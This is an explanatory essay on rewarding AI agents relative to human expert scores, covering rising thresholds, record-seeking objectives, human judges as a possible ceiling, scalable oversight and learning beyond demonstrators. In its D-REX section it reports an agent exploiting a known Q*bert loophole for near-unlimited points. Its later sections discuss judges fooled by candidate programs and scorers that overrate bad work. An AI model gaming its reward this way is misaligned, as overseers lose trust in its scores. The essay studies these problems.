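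These methods make a model more reliable at reaching a maximum that the task sets. If a kernel-writing agent's reward were capped at a 4× speedup, they wouldn't train it to favor a 9× speedup over a 5× one. The method in the last row of the table comes closer, because its extra score ranks correct solutions against one another. It raised the larger model's average by 1.5 points over ordinary GRPO but made no clear difference to the smaller one. Its value depends on whether the reward model scores better correct solutions above worse ones.

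## References that rise as the agent improves

A reward capped at a fixed expert score gives the agent nothing more to learn from once it reaches that score. The obvious alternative is a reference that rises as the agent improves, such as its best score so far or its recent scores.

### The agent as its own opponent

In one sense, every policy-gradient method already uses a rising reference, because its baseline rises as the agent improves. Subtracting the agent's record from its reward doesn't affect learning under GRPO or RLOO, since both cancel any constant shared by the rewards they compare. A moving reference affects learning only if the designer does more than subtract it, such as rewarding only the scores above it or dividing by the distance to it.

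Suppose the reward is 1 for beating the reference and 0 otherwise, and the agent's last ten scores on the human-normalised scale are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.8. Nine of the ten reach the expert's score of 1.0, so using it as the reference hardly distinguishes between them. The agent's own average, 1.2, separates them much better. The record, 1.8, is hard to beat, particularly if the attempt that set it was lucky.

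Records also get harder to beat as a run goes on. If an agent has stopped improving and its scores vary by chance, its next attempt beats the best of $n$ earlier ones with probability $1/(n+1)$. After 1,000 attempts, only about 0.8% of groups of eight attempts contain a new record, and every attempt in the other groups earns 0. A percentile reference avoids this. If the reference is the level that the top 30% of past attempts reached, an agent that has stopped improving still reaches it 30% of the time, however long the run, and 94% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures.

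Two projects rewarded agents for beating their own earlier results, without using human scores. *Ranked Reward* (Laterre and colleagues, 2018) aimed to apply the methods of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing itself, to puzzles with no opponent. The agent packed boxes into a container, and a packing counted as a win if it beat a set percentile of the agent's recent packings. In 2022, Mandhane and colleagues at DeepMind trained MuZero to choose compression settings for video and gave it a win when it beat a running average of its earlier results on the same video. Its files were about 6% smaller than a standard controller's at the same quality.

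### A threshold that follows the agent's results

Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*, used a percentile to train a research agent. Their system, ARTS, divides machine-learning research between two language models. One, the "scientist", looks through the experiments so far, picks one to build on and proposes a change. The other writes and runs the code. In the version that learns as it searches, the scientist is a 4-billion-parameter model, and GRPO updates it after each group of eight experiments. An experiment earns:

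- −0.5 if it produces no valid score;
- −0.2 if it scores below the starting solution;
- 0 if it matches or beats the starting solution but falls below the 70th percentile of all scores so far;
- 1 if it reaches that percentile.

The researchers used the best human result only for reporting, not in this reward. They reported scores on a scale where the starting solution is 0 and the human best is 1. In one task, a maze that the player sees only in part, the trained scientist's solutions averaged 53.0 points, above the human best of 52.5. The same model averaged 30.4 without training.

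Juneja and colleagues compared four rewards on three tasks, one of classifying pictures of clothing and two from game theory:

| Which experiments earn the top reward | Mean normalised score |
|---|---|
| Any that beat the starting solution | 0.21 |
| Any that score at least 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Any that beat the best score so far | 0.29 |
| Any that reach the 70th percentile so far | 1.03 |

The rising threshold did much better than the alternatives, probably because most experiments soon beat the starting solution, while few set a record. The comparison with the fixed threshold of 0.80 is less informative. If that threshold applies to raw scores, as the paper's notation suggests, the starting solutions of two tasks already exceed it (0.848 and 1.023), while the best human result on the third is only 0.5. A fixed threshold at each task's human best would have been a fairer comparison. The rewards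 also differ in other ways. Two of the losing versions have no penalties, and the one with the 0.80 threshold gives partial credit of 0.2.

The figure of 1.03 is puzzling because the raw scores behind it, 0.958, 2.000 and 0.250, almost exactly match those of a different system in the paper's main results, ARTS with OpenAI's o3 as the scientist and no training during the search. In those results, the trained small model has scores of 0.948, 1.442 and 0.344, which works out to a mean of 0.76, and the same model without training has a mean of 0.71. If 0.76 is the right figure, the rising threshold still beats the other three by a wide margin, but then those three left the model far worse than no training, perhaps because they had a smaller budget. Either way, the comparison is weak evidence for the size of the effect.

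The percentile can also lag behind the agent, because it counts every score since the search began. Suppose the first 80 experiments score between 0 and 1, and then the scientist finds an idea that lifts every later score to about 1.2. All the new experiments earn a reward of 1, so the agent learns nothing from them until they make up more than 30% of the total, which takes 35 experiments. If there had been 800 early experiments, it would take 343. *Ranked Reward* uses a percentile of recent results only, which catches up sooner.

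### A human reference that stops counting once the agent passes it

*HARNESSTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) combines the agent's own record with a fixed reference, which for some tasks is the best human result. It trains a language model to write harnesses, which are the instructions, tools and controls that surround another model while it works. Training doesn't change this second model, the executor, which uses each harness to look for a better solution to one hard problem. Every attempt in a round starts from the best solution so far, and a new solution replaces it only if it is better.

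Write $b$ for the record at the start of the round, $u$ for the fixed reference and $s$ for the best score an attempt finds. Leaving out tiny constants, the attempt's gain is

$$g = \begin{cases} \dfrac{s-b}{u-b} & \text{if the record is below the reference,} \\[2ex] \dfrac{s-b}{|b|} & \text{once it has reached the reference.} \end{cases}$$

Below the reference, the reward for a positive gain $g$ is $3\tanh(g/3)$, which is close to $g$ for small gains and levels off at 3. The reward for a loss is $g$, but never less than −1. Past the reference, the reward is $g$, limited to between −1 and 5. Invalid attempts receive −1 in both cases.

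Gains usually shrink as the record approaches the reference. Because RLOO preserves the size of rewards, these smaller gains would count for less and less without the division. With it, closing 40% of the remaining gap earns the same reward at every stage.

Suppose the reference is 1 and the record is 0.95. An attempt that scores 0.97 has gained 0.02, which is 40% of the remaining gap, so it earns $3\tanh(0.4/3)$, or about 0.40. If the record is already 1, an attempt at 1.02 has made the same gain but earns only 0.02. The table shows what a gain of 0.02 earns at other points:

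| Record before the attempt | Reward for a gain of 0.02 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.99 | 1.75 |
| 0.999 | 3.00 |
| 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 1.10 | 0.018 |

The reward for the same improvement grows 75-fold as the record climbs from 0.50 to just below the human reference, then drops to 1/150 of its peak just past it. Better scores still earn more beyond that point, so the reference does not cap the reward.

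### What reaches the update

The drop in the advantage is much smaller than the drop in the reward, because two more steps come in between. If all the valid rewards in a group lie within 0.001 of one another, their average replaces them. The advantage is then

$$A_k = 0.7\,A_k^{\text{RLOO}} + 0.3\left(w_k - \frac{1}{K}\right),$$

where $K$ is the size of the group and $w_k$ is a weight that favours the best attempts. The weights come from a softmax, a formula that turns rewards into shares adding up to 1. Ma and colleagues scale it by the spread of the valid rewards in the group, so the best attempt gets a large share even if it wins by a little.

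Take a group of four in which one attempt beats the record and the other three match it. The best attempt then has a weight of 0.95, whatever the size of its gain, unless the tie rule applies:

| Gain | Reward, record 0.95 | Advantage, record 0.95 | Reward, record 1 | Advantage, record 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.002 | 0.21 |
| 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.0005 | 0 |

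For the gain of 0.02, the reward falls to a twentieth at the human reference, but the advantage falls only by about half. Nearly all of the remaining advantage comes from the extra weight on the best attempt. For the smallest gain, the tie rule removes the signal. Past the reference, an attempt with a gain just above 0.1% of the record therefore gets an advantage of about 0.21, while one just below that threshold gets nothing.

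The tie rule is meant to keep luck in the executor's work from looking like a better harness, though Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold on size cannot distinguish a genuine gain from a lucky one. The rule doesn't apply when another valid attempt falls clearly short of the record, because the rewards are then further apart. Even then, the model learns to avoid the bad harness but gets almost no credit for a tiny improvement. For example, if one attempt gains 0.0001, two match the record and one loses 5%, the best attempt has an advantage of 0.037 and the two that match have 0.036.

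### HarnessTTT against the human references

The researchers ran the system with two sizes of model. In the runs with the 27-billion-parameter model, the best human score was the reference on four tasks. The Erdős minimum-overlap task is to split the whole numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two sets of equal size so that no difference between a member of one set and a member of the other occurs too often. The Hadamard task is to find a matrix with a large determinant. The other two tasks are past programming contests, AHC039 on laying a fishing net and AHC058 on planning production.

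| Task | Best human (the reference) | HarnessTTT, 27B | Harness moved to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380902 | 0.380868 |
| Hadamard | 0.935673 | 0.806604 | 0.935673 |
| AHC039 | 566,997 | 564,457 | 569,409 |
| AHC058 (millions) | 847.67 | 841.39 | 850.80 |

With its own executor, the system beat the human on one of the four tasks and came within 1% of the human's score on the two contests. The results in the last column also used a much stronger executor and more search, so they are weak evidence about the reward. Every figure comes from a single run.

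Even the success on the Erdős problem doesn't test learning past the human reference, because the run beat the human only in the last of its 20 rounds. It never used the reward formula for results past that reference. The evaluator divides 0.380922 by the result, so higher scores are better, and the human reference scores 0.999987. The record before the last round seems to have been 0.999925, and the winning solution scored 1.000053. That gain earned a reward of about 1.8, but the switch in formulas is so sharp that an equal gain one round later would have earned 0.00013, far below the tie threshold.

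In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues started a new search from the winning solution. The search lowered the result from 0.380902 to 0.380868 and made progress in most rounds. But the total improvement was about 0.009%, so under the published formula no single gain could have reached a tenth of the tie threshold. The model could have learned to avoid failures and clearly worse harnesses, but it could hardly have learned from the improvements. The results probably kept getting better because each round started from the best solution so far, which works even when the model learns nothing.

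The smaller runs, with 9 billion parameters, are better evidence of progress beyond a reference, though the reference was not human. It was the best published result from a model of at most 10 billion parameters. The runs reached 0.921 on Hadamard, where the reference was 0.576, and 714 million on AHC058, where it was 525 million. Without training, the model reached only 0.517 and 563 million by revising its harnesses from feedback. The improvements over the references were large enough that the later formula still gave them a useful reward.

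The smaller model beat the larger one on Hadamard, but we can't tell whether a lower reference helped, because the smaller model also wrote 32 harnesses per round instead of 8 and could test its solutions more often.

Ma and colleagues did compare ways of updating the model, training on circle packing and Hadamard for 15 rounds. They scaled the scores so that their own rule, RLOO with extra weight on the best attempt, finished at 1. GRPO reached 0.38 and 0.26 on the two tasks, and a model with no training reached 0.14 and 0.21. These results support their rule, though again with one run per condition. They don't test the reference, which was the same throughout, and no experiment removed the switch or moved it to a higher score.

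### Training for a record instead of a good average

Giving extra weight to the best attempt partly addresses a more general complaint about reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) point out that reinforcement learning usually maximizes the average reward, which makes sense for an agent that people will use repeatedly. But someone looking for a new record needs only one excellent solution and can discard the agent afterwards.

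Suppose one policy matches the record on every attempt, for a reward of 1.00. Another fails 99 times out of 100, for a reward of 0, and beats the record once, for 1.05. The average rewards are 1.00 and about 0.01, so ordinary training strongly favors the first policy, even though it will never find anything new and the second has a 99% chance of beating the record at least once in 512 attempts.

In their example, a kernel's record time is 2,000 microseconds. Getting to 1,900 may take a breakthrough, yet a reward based on speed rises by only 5%. GRPO rescales small differences, but a single failure in the group undoes much of the benefit. Suppose one of four kernels doesn't run, two match the record and one takes 1,900 microseconds. If the reward is speed relative to the record, GRPO gives the breakthrough an advantage of 0.66 and each kernel that matches the record 0.54.

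The system that Yuksekgonul and colleagues built, TTT-Discover, replaces the average with

$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right].$$

When $\beta$ is close to 0, maximising this objective is the same as maximising the average reward $R$. As $\beta$ grows, the best attempts count for more, and in the limit only the maximum counts. In training, each attempt gets a weight proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, and its advantage is that weight divided by the group's average weight, minus 1.

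A constant $\beta$ is hard to choose. A large value makes training unstable early on, when a few attempts are far better than the rest, and a small one leaves almost no signal later, when the gains are tiny. TTT-Discover therefore picks $\beta$ separately for each group, raising it until the weights are uneven by a fixed amount. (The measure is the KL divergence from equal weights, and the target is $\ln 2$, the value one would get by sharing all the weight equally among half of the attempts.) Feng and colleagues' learning rule sets its $\beta$ on the same principle. For the four kernels, the result is very different from GRPO's:

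| Kernel | Reward | GRPO advantage | Share of weight | Advantage with adaptive $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not run | 0 | −1.73 | 0% | −1.00 |
| 2,000 microseconds (two of these) | 1.00 | 0.54 | 11% each | −0.55 |
| 1,900 microseconds | 1.05 | 0.66 | 77% | 2.09 |

Under GRPO, matching the record is nearly as good as breaking it. Under the new objective, training makes a kernel that only matches the record less likely. (The actual system compares each attempt with the others in its group, leaving itself out, which makes the best attempt's advantage larger still.)

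Like Feng and colleagues' rule, the adaptive $\beta$ cancels a change of units, so a human score used only as the unit of reward has no effect. Yuksekgonul and colleagues didn't use a human score in the reward, which for a kernel is proportional to one over its running time. The weight given to a better attempt also doesn't drop when the agent passes the human. If three attempts tie and a fourth is better, the fourth gets 81% of the weight whether it is better by 0.02 or by 0.0001. HarnessTTT would ignore the smaller gain past its reference. The adaptive $\beta$ also gives a lucky timing as much weight as a real gain, which is a problem for kernels but not for mathematical constructions that a program can check exactly.

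TTT-Discover raises its starting point by storing earlier solutions and beginning most attempts from one of them. It chooses among them by the best result each has led to so far, rather than the average, with a bonus for promising solutions it has seldom tried. Each training step takes eight starting points and makes 64 attempts from each. Attempts are compared only with others from the same starting point, so an improvement on a strong solution isn't measured against an easy gain on a weak one.

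### TTT-Discover against the best humans

The researchers trained an open model with 120 billion parameters for 50 steps on most problems, at a cost of about $500 each:

| Problem | Best human | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9591 |
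| TriMul kernel on an H100 GPU (microseconds) | 1,371 | 1,161 |
| TriMul kernel on an A100 GPU (microseconds) | 4,532 | 2,198 |
| MLA-Decode kernel on an MI300X GPU (microseconds) | 1,654 | 1,669 |
| AHC039 (higher is better) | 566,997 | 567,062 |
| AHC058, in millions (higher is better) | 847.67 | 848.41 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The system beat the best human result on every problem here except the MLA-Decode kernel, where it was no better than the top human entry on any of three machines. The margins vary widely. On the A100, its TriMul kernel is twice as fast as the best human's, although the training reward used only H100 times. On AHC039, it won by 0.01%, starting from an AI-written program that would already have come fifth.

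A small margin can still be a real advance. On the Erdős problem, mathematicians have proved that the answer lies above 0.379005, so nobody can improve on the human result by more than about 0.5%. But we can infer little about the training objective from beating the human, because the same model did so without training, reaching 0.380906 in the best of 25,600 independent attempts. It also beat the human on the second autocorrelation inequality, with 0.9344. On the TriMul kernel, however, its fastest independent attempt took 5,390 microseconds on the H100, about four times the human's time.

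That kernel is also the one problem on which Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared objectives. They timed these versions with their own equipment, so the figure for the full system differs a little from the official one:

| Objective | Starts from earlier solutions? | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive $\beta$ | yes | 1,203 |
| Constant $\beta$ of 2 | yes | 1,484 |
| Average reward | yes | 1,986 |
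| No training | yes | 2,061 |
| Adaptive $\beta$ | no | 5,274 |
| Average reward | no | 5,329 |

The first four rows support the case against averages. Training on the average reward cut the best time by only 4% compared with no training, while the adaptive objective cut it by 42% and was the only one of the four to beat the human's 1,371. But the last two rows show that the objective made almost no difference when every attempt started from scratch. The gain came from combining the adaptive objective with building on earlier solutions, and building on earlier solutions contributed more.

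The comparison covers one kernel, with one run per version, and the researchers say that further tuning might help the alternatives. The effect of the constant $\beta$ depends on the units of the reward, so its result may partly reflect a poorly chosen value.

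## When human judgement, not the reward formula, is the limit

Most of the experiments so far scored attempts automatically, by timing a kernel or counting game points. The human expert only provided a result for comparison. But experts often also demonstrate the task or grade the agent's work, and in those roles they can limit the agent even when the reward has no cap.

### Unit, example and judge

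If the reward has no cap and uses an expert's running time only as its unit, the expert does not limit the agent. A faster program earns more reward even if it uses a method that the expert has never heard of and would not understand.

An agent can also learn to race by copying an expert driver, with training that measures how closely its steering and braking match hers. If she brakes 20 metres too early at a bend, an agent that brakes later gets round faster but matches her less well, so training pushes it back towards her mistake. Here the expert does limit the agent. (The copy may end up slightly better than the original. As Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) note in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, this can happen when the demonstrator's mistakes are more or less random.)

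If an expert grades an agent's essays rather than writing one for it to copy, the agent can learn to write better than she can, provided that she gives better essays higher marks. Her ability to judge essays therefore limits what the agent learns. If she mistakes an original argument for a muddled one, she gives the essay a low mark, and training makes such arguments rarer.

### The argument for a ceiling

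Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make the best-known case that human judges hold agents back. Their argument has six steps:

1. Developers of language models usually base the reward on what the essay calls human prejudgement. An expert looks at what the agent did or proposed and decides whether it is good, or picks the best of several options.
2. The expert decides without seeing the consequences.
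3. The reward therefore measures the expert's opinion of an action, not its effect on the world.
4. Some strategies work better than the expert thinks.
5. Training favours only what earns more reward.
6. So the agent cannot discover better strategies that the expert underrates.

Silver and Sutton conclude that relying on human prejudgement usually leads to "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance". They recommend grounded rewards, which come from the environment. A health assistant's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor's could depend on exam results.

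People can also provide grounded rewards. Someone who eats a cake and says it was tasty is reporting a consequence, while an expert who approves of the recipe after reading it is predicting one. Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on predictions like the expert's, but not to human feedback in general.

The six steps are convincing, but they don't prove the essay's later claim that agents trained this way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". Step 6 rules out only the strategies that the expert underrates. She may still recognise an excellent strategy that she would never have thought of herself. How much an agent can learn from a human judge therefore depends on how often people can recognise good work that they could not produce.

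### Recognising what one could not produce

Checking a solution is often easier than producing one, according to Wei in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. A team of engineers may need years to build a site like Instagram, but any user can soon tell whether it works. Wei also notes that checking can be harder. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can invent a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. Silver and Sutton worry about cases like the diet, whose value depends on consequences that a judge cannot see in advance.

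*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) suggests why this asymmetry might help training. A rule for judging answers can be simpler than a rule for producing them, and a learner may need fewer examples to pick up the simpler rule.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested the asymmetry on people. Their 32 participants, all with bachelor's degrees, answered hard multiple-choice questions in mathematics and English. Participants also judged pairs of worked answers from an AI model and then gave an answer of their own. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

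| Test and AI model | People alone | AI alone | People judging two AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B model | 43.75 | 46.09 | 53.12 |
| Mathematics, 72B model | 43.75 | 63.28 | 68.75 |
| English, 7B model | 34.38 | 52.34 | 59.38 |
| English, 72B model | 34.38 | 65.62 | 67.19 |

In mathematics with the larger model, people scored 43.75% alone and 68.75% as judges, a gain of 25 points. But someone who copied one of the two AI answers at random would score about 63% on average, so judgement added perhaps 5.5 points. The smaller gain is the one that matters for training, because an agent learns from a judge only if the judge prefers its better attempts to its average ones.

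By this measure, the participants could still improve on a model that was much better at mathematics than they were. In English, their contribution fell from 7 points with the smaller model to 1.6 with the larger one, or about one question in 64. Showing participants the AI's critiques of the answers helped a little in mathematics, where accuracy with the larger model rose to 70.31%. Adding critiques of those critiques lowered it to 65.62%. All the questions had one correct answer, so the experiment does not show whether people can judge which of two good essays is better.

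### How good the judge has to be

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, take Silver and Sutton's side and write that a model cannot climb above its judge's ability to discriminate. Their own mathematics points to a milder conclusion. Suppose that each attempt has a true quality $G$ and that the judge gives it a score $P$. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between them is $\rho$. An agent makes $N$ attempts and keeps the judge's favourite, $i^*$. On average, the true quality of the favourite is

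$$\mathbb{E}[G_{i^*}] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i P_i\right].$$

The proof splits $G$ into $\rho P$ and a remainder that is unrelated to the judge's score. Choosing the highest $P$ leaves the remainder at its average of zero, so only $\rho P$ improves.

With 16 attempts, the highest score averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect judge therefore picks an attempt 1.77 standard deviations better than average, a judge with a correlation of 0.5 picks one 0.88 better, and a judge with no correlation picks an average attempt. The judge with a correlation of 0.5 needs about 31 attempts to do as well as a perfect judge does with four. In this model, expected quality keeps rising with $N$ for any correlation above zero, so a poor judge increases the number of attempts needed but doesn't limit the quality they can reach.

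The model's weak point is its assumption that the correlation stays the same among the best-looking attempts. Reddy M and Karmakar show what can happen when it doesn't. They had a learned judge choose among short programs by their surface features, without running them. Its choices improved as the number of candidates grew to about 512, then got worse. With 2,048 candidates, the programs it chose gave the right output on 10% of the test inputs, compared with 83% for programs chosen by running them. A simple judge of this kind is probably much easier to fool than a human expert, but the same thing could happen to an expert on a smaller scale. If an agent already writes better than the expert, she needs to be able to rank the essays it writes now, and her ability to rank all essays from terrible to superb matters little.

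### Winning against the expert's answer

A judge can also compare the agent's answer with an expert's answer to the same question, and the agent's reward is then its rate of wins. A standard assumption is that the win rate depends on the agent's lead $d$ through a logistic curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dd} = p(1-p)$$

The slope on the right is the extra reward for a small improvement. The table also includes a judge who sees no difference between answers that are more than one unit better than the expert's:

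| Agent's lead over the expert | Win rate | Slope | Win rate with the less perceptive judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.73 |

With the perceptive judge, an agent three units ahead still gets a higher reward by improving, but the improvement is harder to detect because the agent already wins nearly every comparison. Detecting the same small improvement takes about 5.5 times as many comparisons with a three-unit lead as at parity, and about 38 times as many with a five-unit lead. With the less perceptive judge, improving beyond a one-unit lead does not change the reward, so even a million comparisons would not reveal the improvement.

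The two problems need different remedies. If the win rate is flattening near 1, the designer can replace the expert's answer with a stronger one. Against an answer three units better than the expert's, an agent that is also three units better has a win rate of 0.50, and the slope returns to 0.25. A stronger answer doesn't help if the judge can't see the difference between it and the agent's. Both look equally good to her, so the agent wins half the time however much it improves. Since the logistic curve flattens close to 1, a win rate that levels off well below 1 suggests that the agent has stopped improving or that the judge can't see its improvements.

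### A model that judges its own stories

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) avoided flattening in *Rubric Curriculum RL* by comparing the agent with itself. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to write short fiction. The model wrote several stories for each prompt, a judge compared every pair, and each story's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. Each comparison has one winner, so the rewards for a prompt's stories always average 0.5, however good the stories become.

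The judge was a frozen copy of the same model from before training, so it could write no better than the agent could at the start, but the agent still improved a good deal. Three professional annotators compared 500 pairs of stories each and preferred the trained model's 70.5% of the time, a lead of about 0.87 on the logistic scale. When GPT-5.2 judged the stories, the trained model's win rate against a model twice its size rose from 12.1% to 40.0%.

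In a field without right answers, this judge trained a model to write better than the judge itself does. That is good evidence that a judge's own writing ability is not a ceiling for the model it trains. But the trained model still lost to larger models more often than it won, and nobody compared it with expert writers, so we learn little about where a human expert's ceiling would be.

The experiments also show that a judge can become less useful as training continues. When the researchers trained models on a single criterion, such as character development, performance on that criterion kept rising for 200 steps, but the overall quality of the stories peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. The full method therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps and gives it half of the total weight, though people still had to write the criteria.

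The researchers also tested simpler versions against the untrained model:

| How the judge rewarded stories | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Absolute marks, all criteria from the start | 57.5% |
| Comparisons, all criteria from the start | 69.6% |
| Absolute marks, criteria added gradually | 55.7% |
| Comparisons, criteria added gradually | 73.9% |

Most of the gain in fiction came from comparing stories instead of scoring each one separately. On health questions, separate scores did almost as well as comparisons if the criteria were introduced gradually. Motwani and colleagues think the two differ because a judge can check a health criterion, such as whether an answer lists every side effect, while the clarity of a plot is a matter of degree.

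*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives a reason for caution about using models as judges. The judge was 15.5 percentage points less accurate on questions where a model needed a user's feedback to correct a flawed answer than on questions where the model could correct it by itself. Judging an answer may generally be easier than producing one, but models seem to fail at both on many of the same questions.

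### Surpassing the demonstrator

Expert demonstrations limit an agent more strictly than expert marks do if the agent only copies the demonstrations. An agent can avoid this limit by working out what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. The driver who brakes too early presumably wants a fast lap, and an agent that infers this from her driving can use reinforcement learning to find a faster one.

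Brown and colleagues proved a theorem about when this must succeed. The agent estimates the reward in each state $s$ as a weighted sum of features, $\hat R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The true reward is $R^*(s) = \hat R(s) + \epsilon(s)$, so $\epsilon(s)$ is the error in that state. Write $J$ for the average total of the true reward, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$ per step. The learned policy is certain to beat the demonstrator if

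$$J_{\text{best}} - J_{\text{demonstrator}} > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is how much the demonstrator could improve. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference in any feature's discounted total between the best policy and the learned policy. The other term uses $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$, the largest error in any state.

The proof splits the gap between the learned policy and the best policy into a difference in estimated reward and a difference in accumulated errors. The difference in estimated reward is at most $\epsilon_\Phi$, because the weights add up to no more than 1. Each policy's errors add up to at most $\|\epsilon\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$, and in the worst case they have opposite signs, so they differ by at most $2\|\epsilon\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$. If the demonstrator falls short of the best policy by more than the sum of these two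 bounds, the learned policy must be better than she is.

For example, let $\gamma$ be 0.99 and the best possible total 100. If the estimated reward is never wrong by more than 0.01 and $\epsilon_\Phi$ is 0.5, the right side comes to 2.5. The agent is sure to surpass a driver who earns 95, but not one who earns 98. (It may surpass her anyway, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.)

The hard part is making the estimate accurate in every state, including those the demonstrator never reached. A faster car will enter bends at speeds she never drove, and her laps contain little information about what is desirable at those speeds.

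Brown and colleagues' method, D-REX, gets more information from demonstrations by generating worse versions of them. It trains an agent to imitate the demonstrator, then adds increasing amounts of random actions to that agent's behaviour. It fits a reward that ranks the less noisy runs higher, on the assumption that noise makes runs worse, and trains a new agent on that reward. The new agent beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 59, plain imitation averaged about 30 and D-REX averaged 95.

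Some of these results make the method look better than it is. The demonstrators were partly trained agents, not human experts, so they left a lot of room for improvement, which the theorem requires. The reported scores come from the best of three training runs. In the game Q\*bert, the agent scored 22,544 against a best demonstration of 850 by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. In Pong, the one failure, the agent lost by an average of 9.5 points, while the best demonstration won by 14.

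### AlphaGo with and without human games

Human examples need not limit an agent if they only give it a starting point. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players. It then improved by playing against itself, with a reward for winning. AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, began with random moves and no human games, and it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee.

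AlphaGo Zero shows that an agent can do without human examples, but learning from them need not keep an agent at human level. The original AlphaGo started with human examples and had already beaten one of the best players in the world. It could exceed human level because its later reward came from winning, not from resembling the players it had copied. Silver and Sutton describe a similar path for AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system.

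In Go, the rules decide who wins, so no judge can underrate a good strategy. A reward based on expert opinion of each move might have underrated one. When AlphaGo played move 37 in the second game against Lee, one of the commentators said he had thought it was a mistake. This is an example of step 4 of Silver and Sutton's argument. A reward based on his first impression would have discouraged the move.

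### Judging the reward instead of the driving

A reward for good motor racing is harder to define than one for Go, because designers don't want a car that wins by ramming its rivals or cutting across corners. Experts spent a long time refining the reward for GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman agent for the racing game Gran Turismo. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried to replace most of that work with language models.

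The researchers gave GPT-4o a one-sentence goal, to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, the model wrote ten reward functions in code. The system selected five of them and trained an agent on each. GPT-4.1 then chose the best agent using video and driving data. One of the researchers watched that agent and wrote comments, which GPT-4o used in the next round.

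For the final test, each agent started last in a four-lap race against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. The researchers disqualified agents that spent more time in collisions or off the track than limits they had set from five GT Sophy agents. They ran each version of their system ten times:

| | Full system | One reward function per round | No human feedback | GT Sophy | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
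| Runs within the limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Runs with a better average place than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – | – |
| Best agent's average distance to the leading car (metres) | 243.0 | 269.1 | 320.2 | 317.8 | 548.5 |

The best agent from the full system finished much closer to the leader than the human expert did. The expert had over 25 years of experience with the series and regularly ranked in the top 5% of players. The agent also beat GT Sophy, but the last row shows the best of ten runs for each version of the system, and only three of the full system's ten runs had a better average place than GT Sophy. The study covers one car on one track.

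Human feedback did not hold the agents at human level here, because the researcher's comments changed the reward function rather than marking each manoeuvre. The reward function then scored the driving from the game's own data. A viewer can see that a car is cutting corners without being able to drive it faster. Silver and Sutton propose a similar arrangement, in which a user's feedback adjusts a reward built from measured signals, so the study is closer to supporting their argument than to refuting it.

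Human feedback was still hard to replace. When a language model wrote the comments instead, seven runs in ten broke the limits on collisions or leaving the track. Similarity to GT Sophy's expert-designed reward mattered much less, with a correlation of only −0.18 with finishing place across the generated reward functions.

Ten people who knew the game judged which agent in each pair was better. They agreed with one another 78.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1 agreed with them 74.1% of the time. If future agents became so good that people's agreement fell to 50%, human feedback could no longer improve the agents' sportsmanship, though researchers could still use the game's clock to make them faster.

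## Capping reward at human level on purpose

The case for capping a reward on purpose is that a scorer can overrate bad work, whereas Silver and Sutton worry about judges who underrate good work. Any reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Designers check it mostly on results that people or earlier models could have produced, and it may be accurate for those. They have rarely checked it on results several times better than an expert's, because hardly any existed. When an agent scores several times higher than an expert, a fault in the scorer may be a more likely explanation than a breakthrough, and training without a cap rewards the agent in either case.

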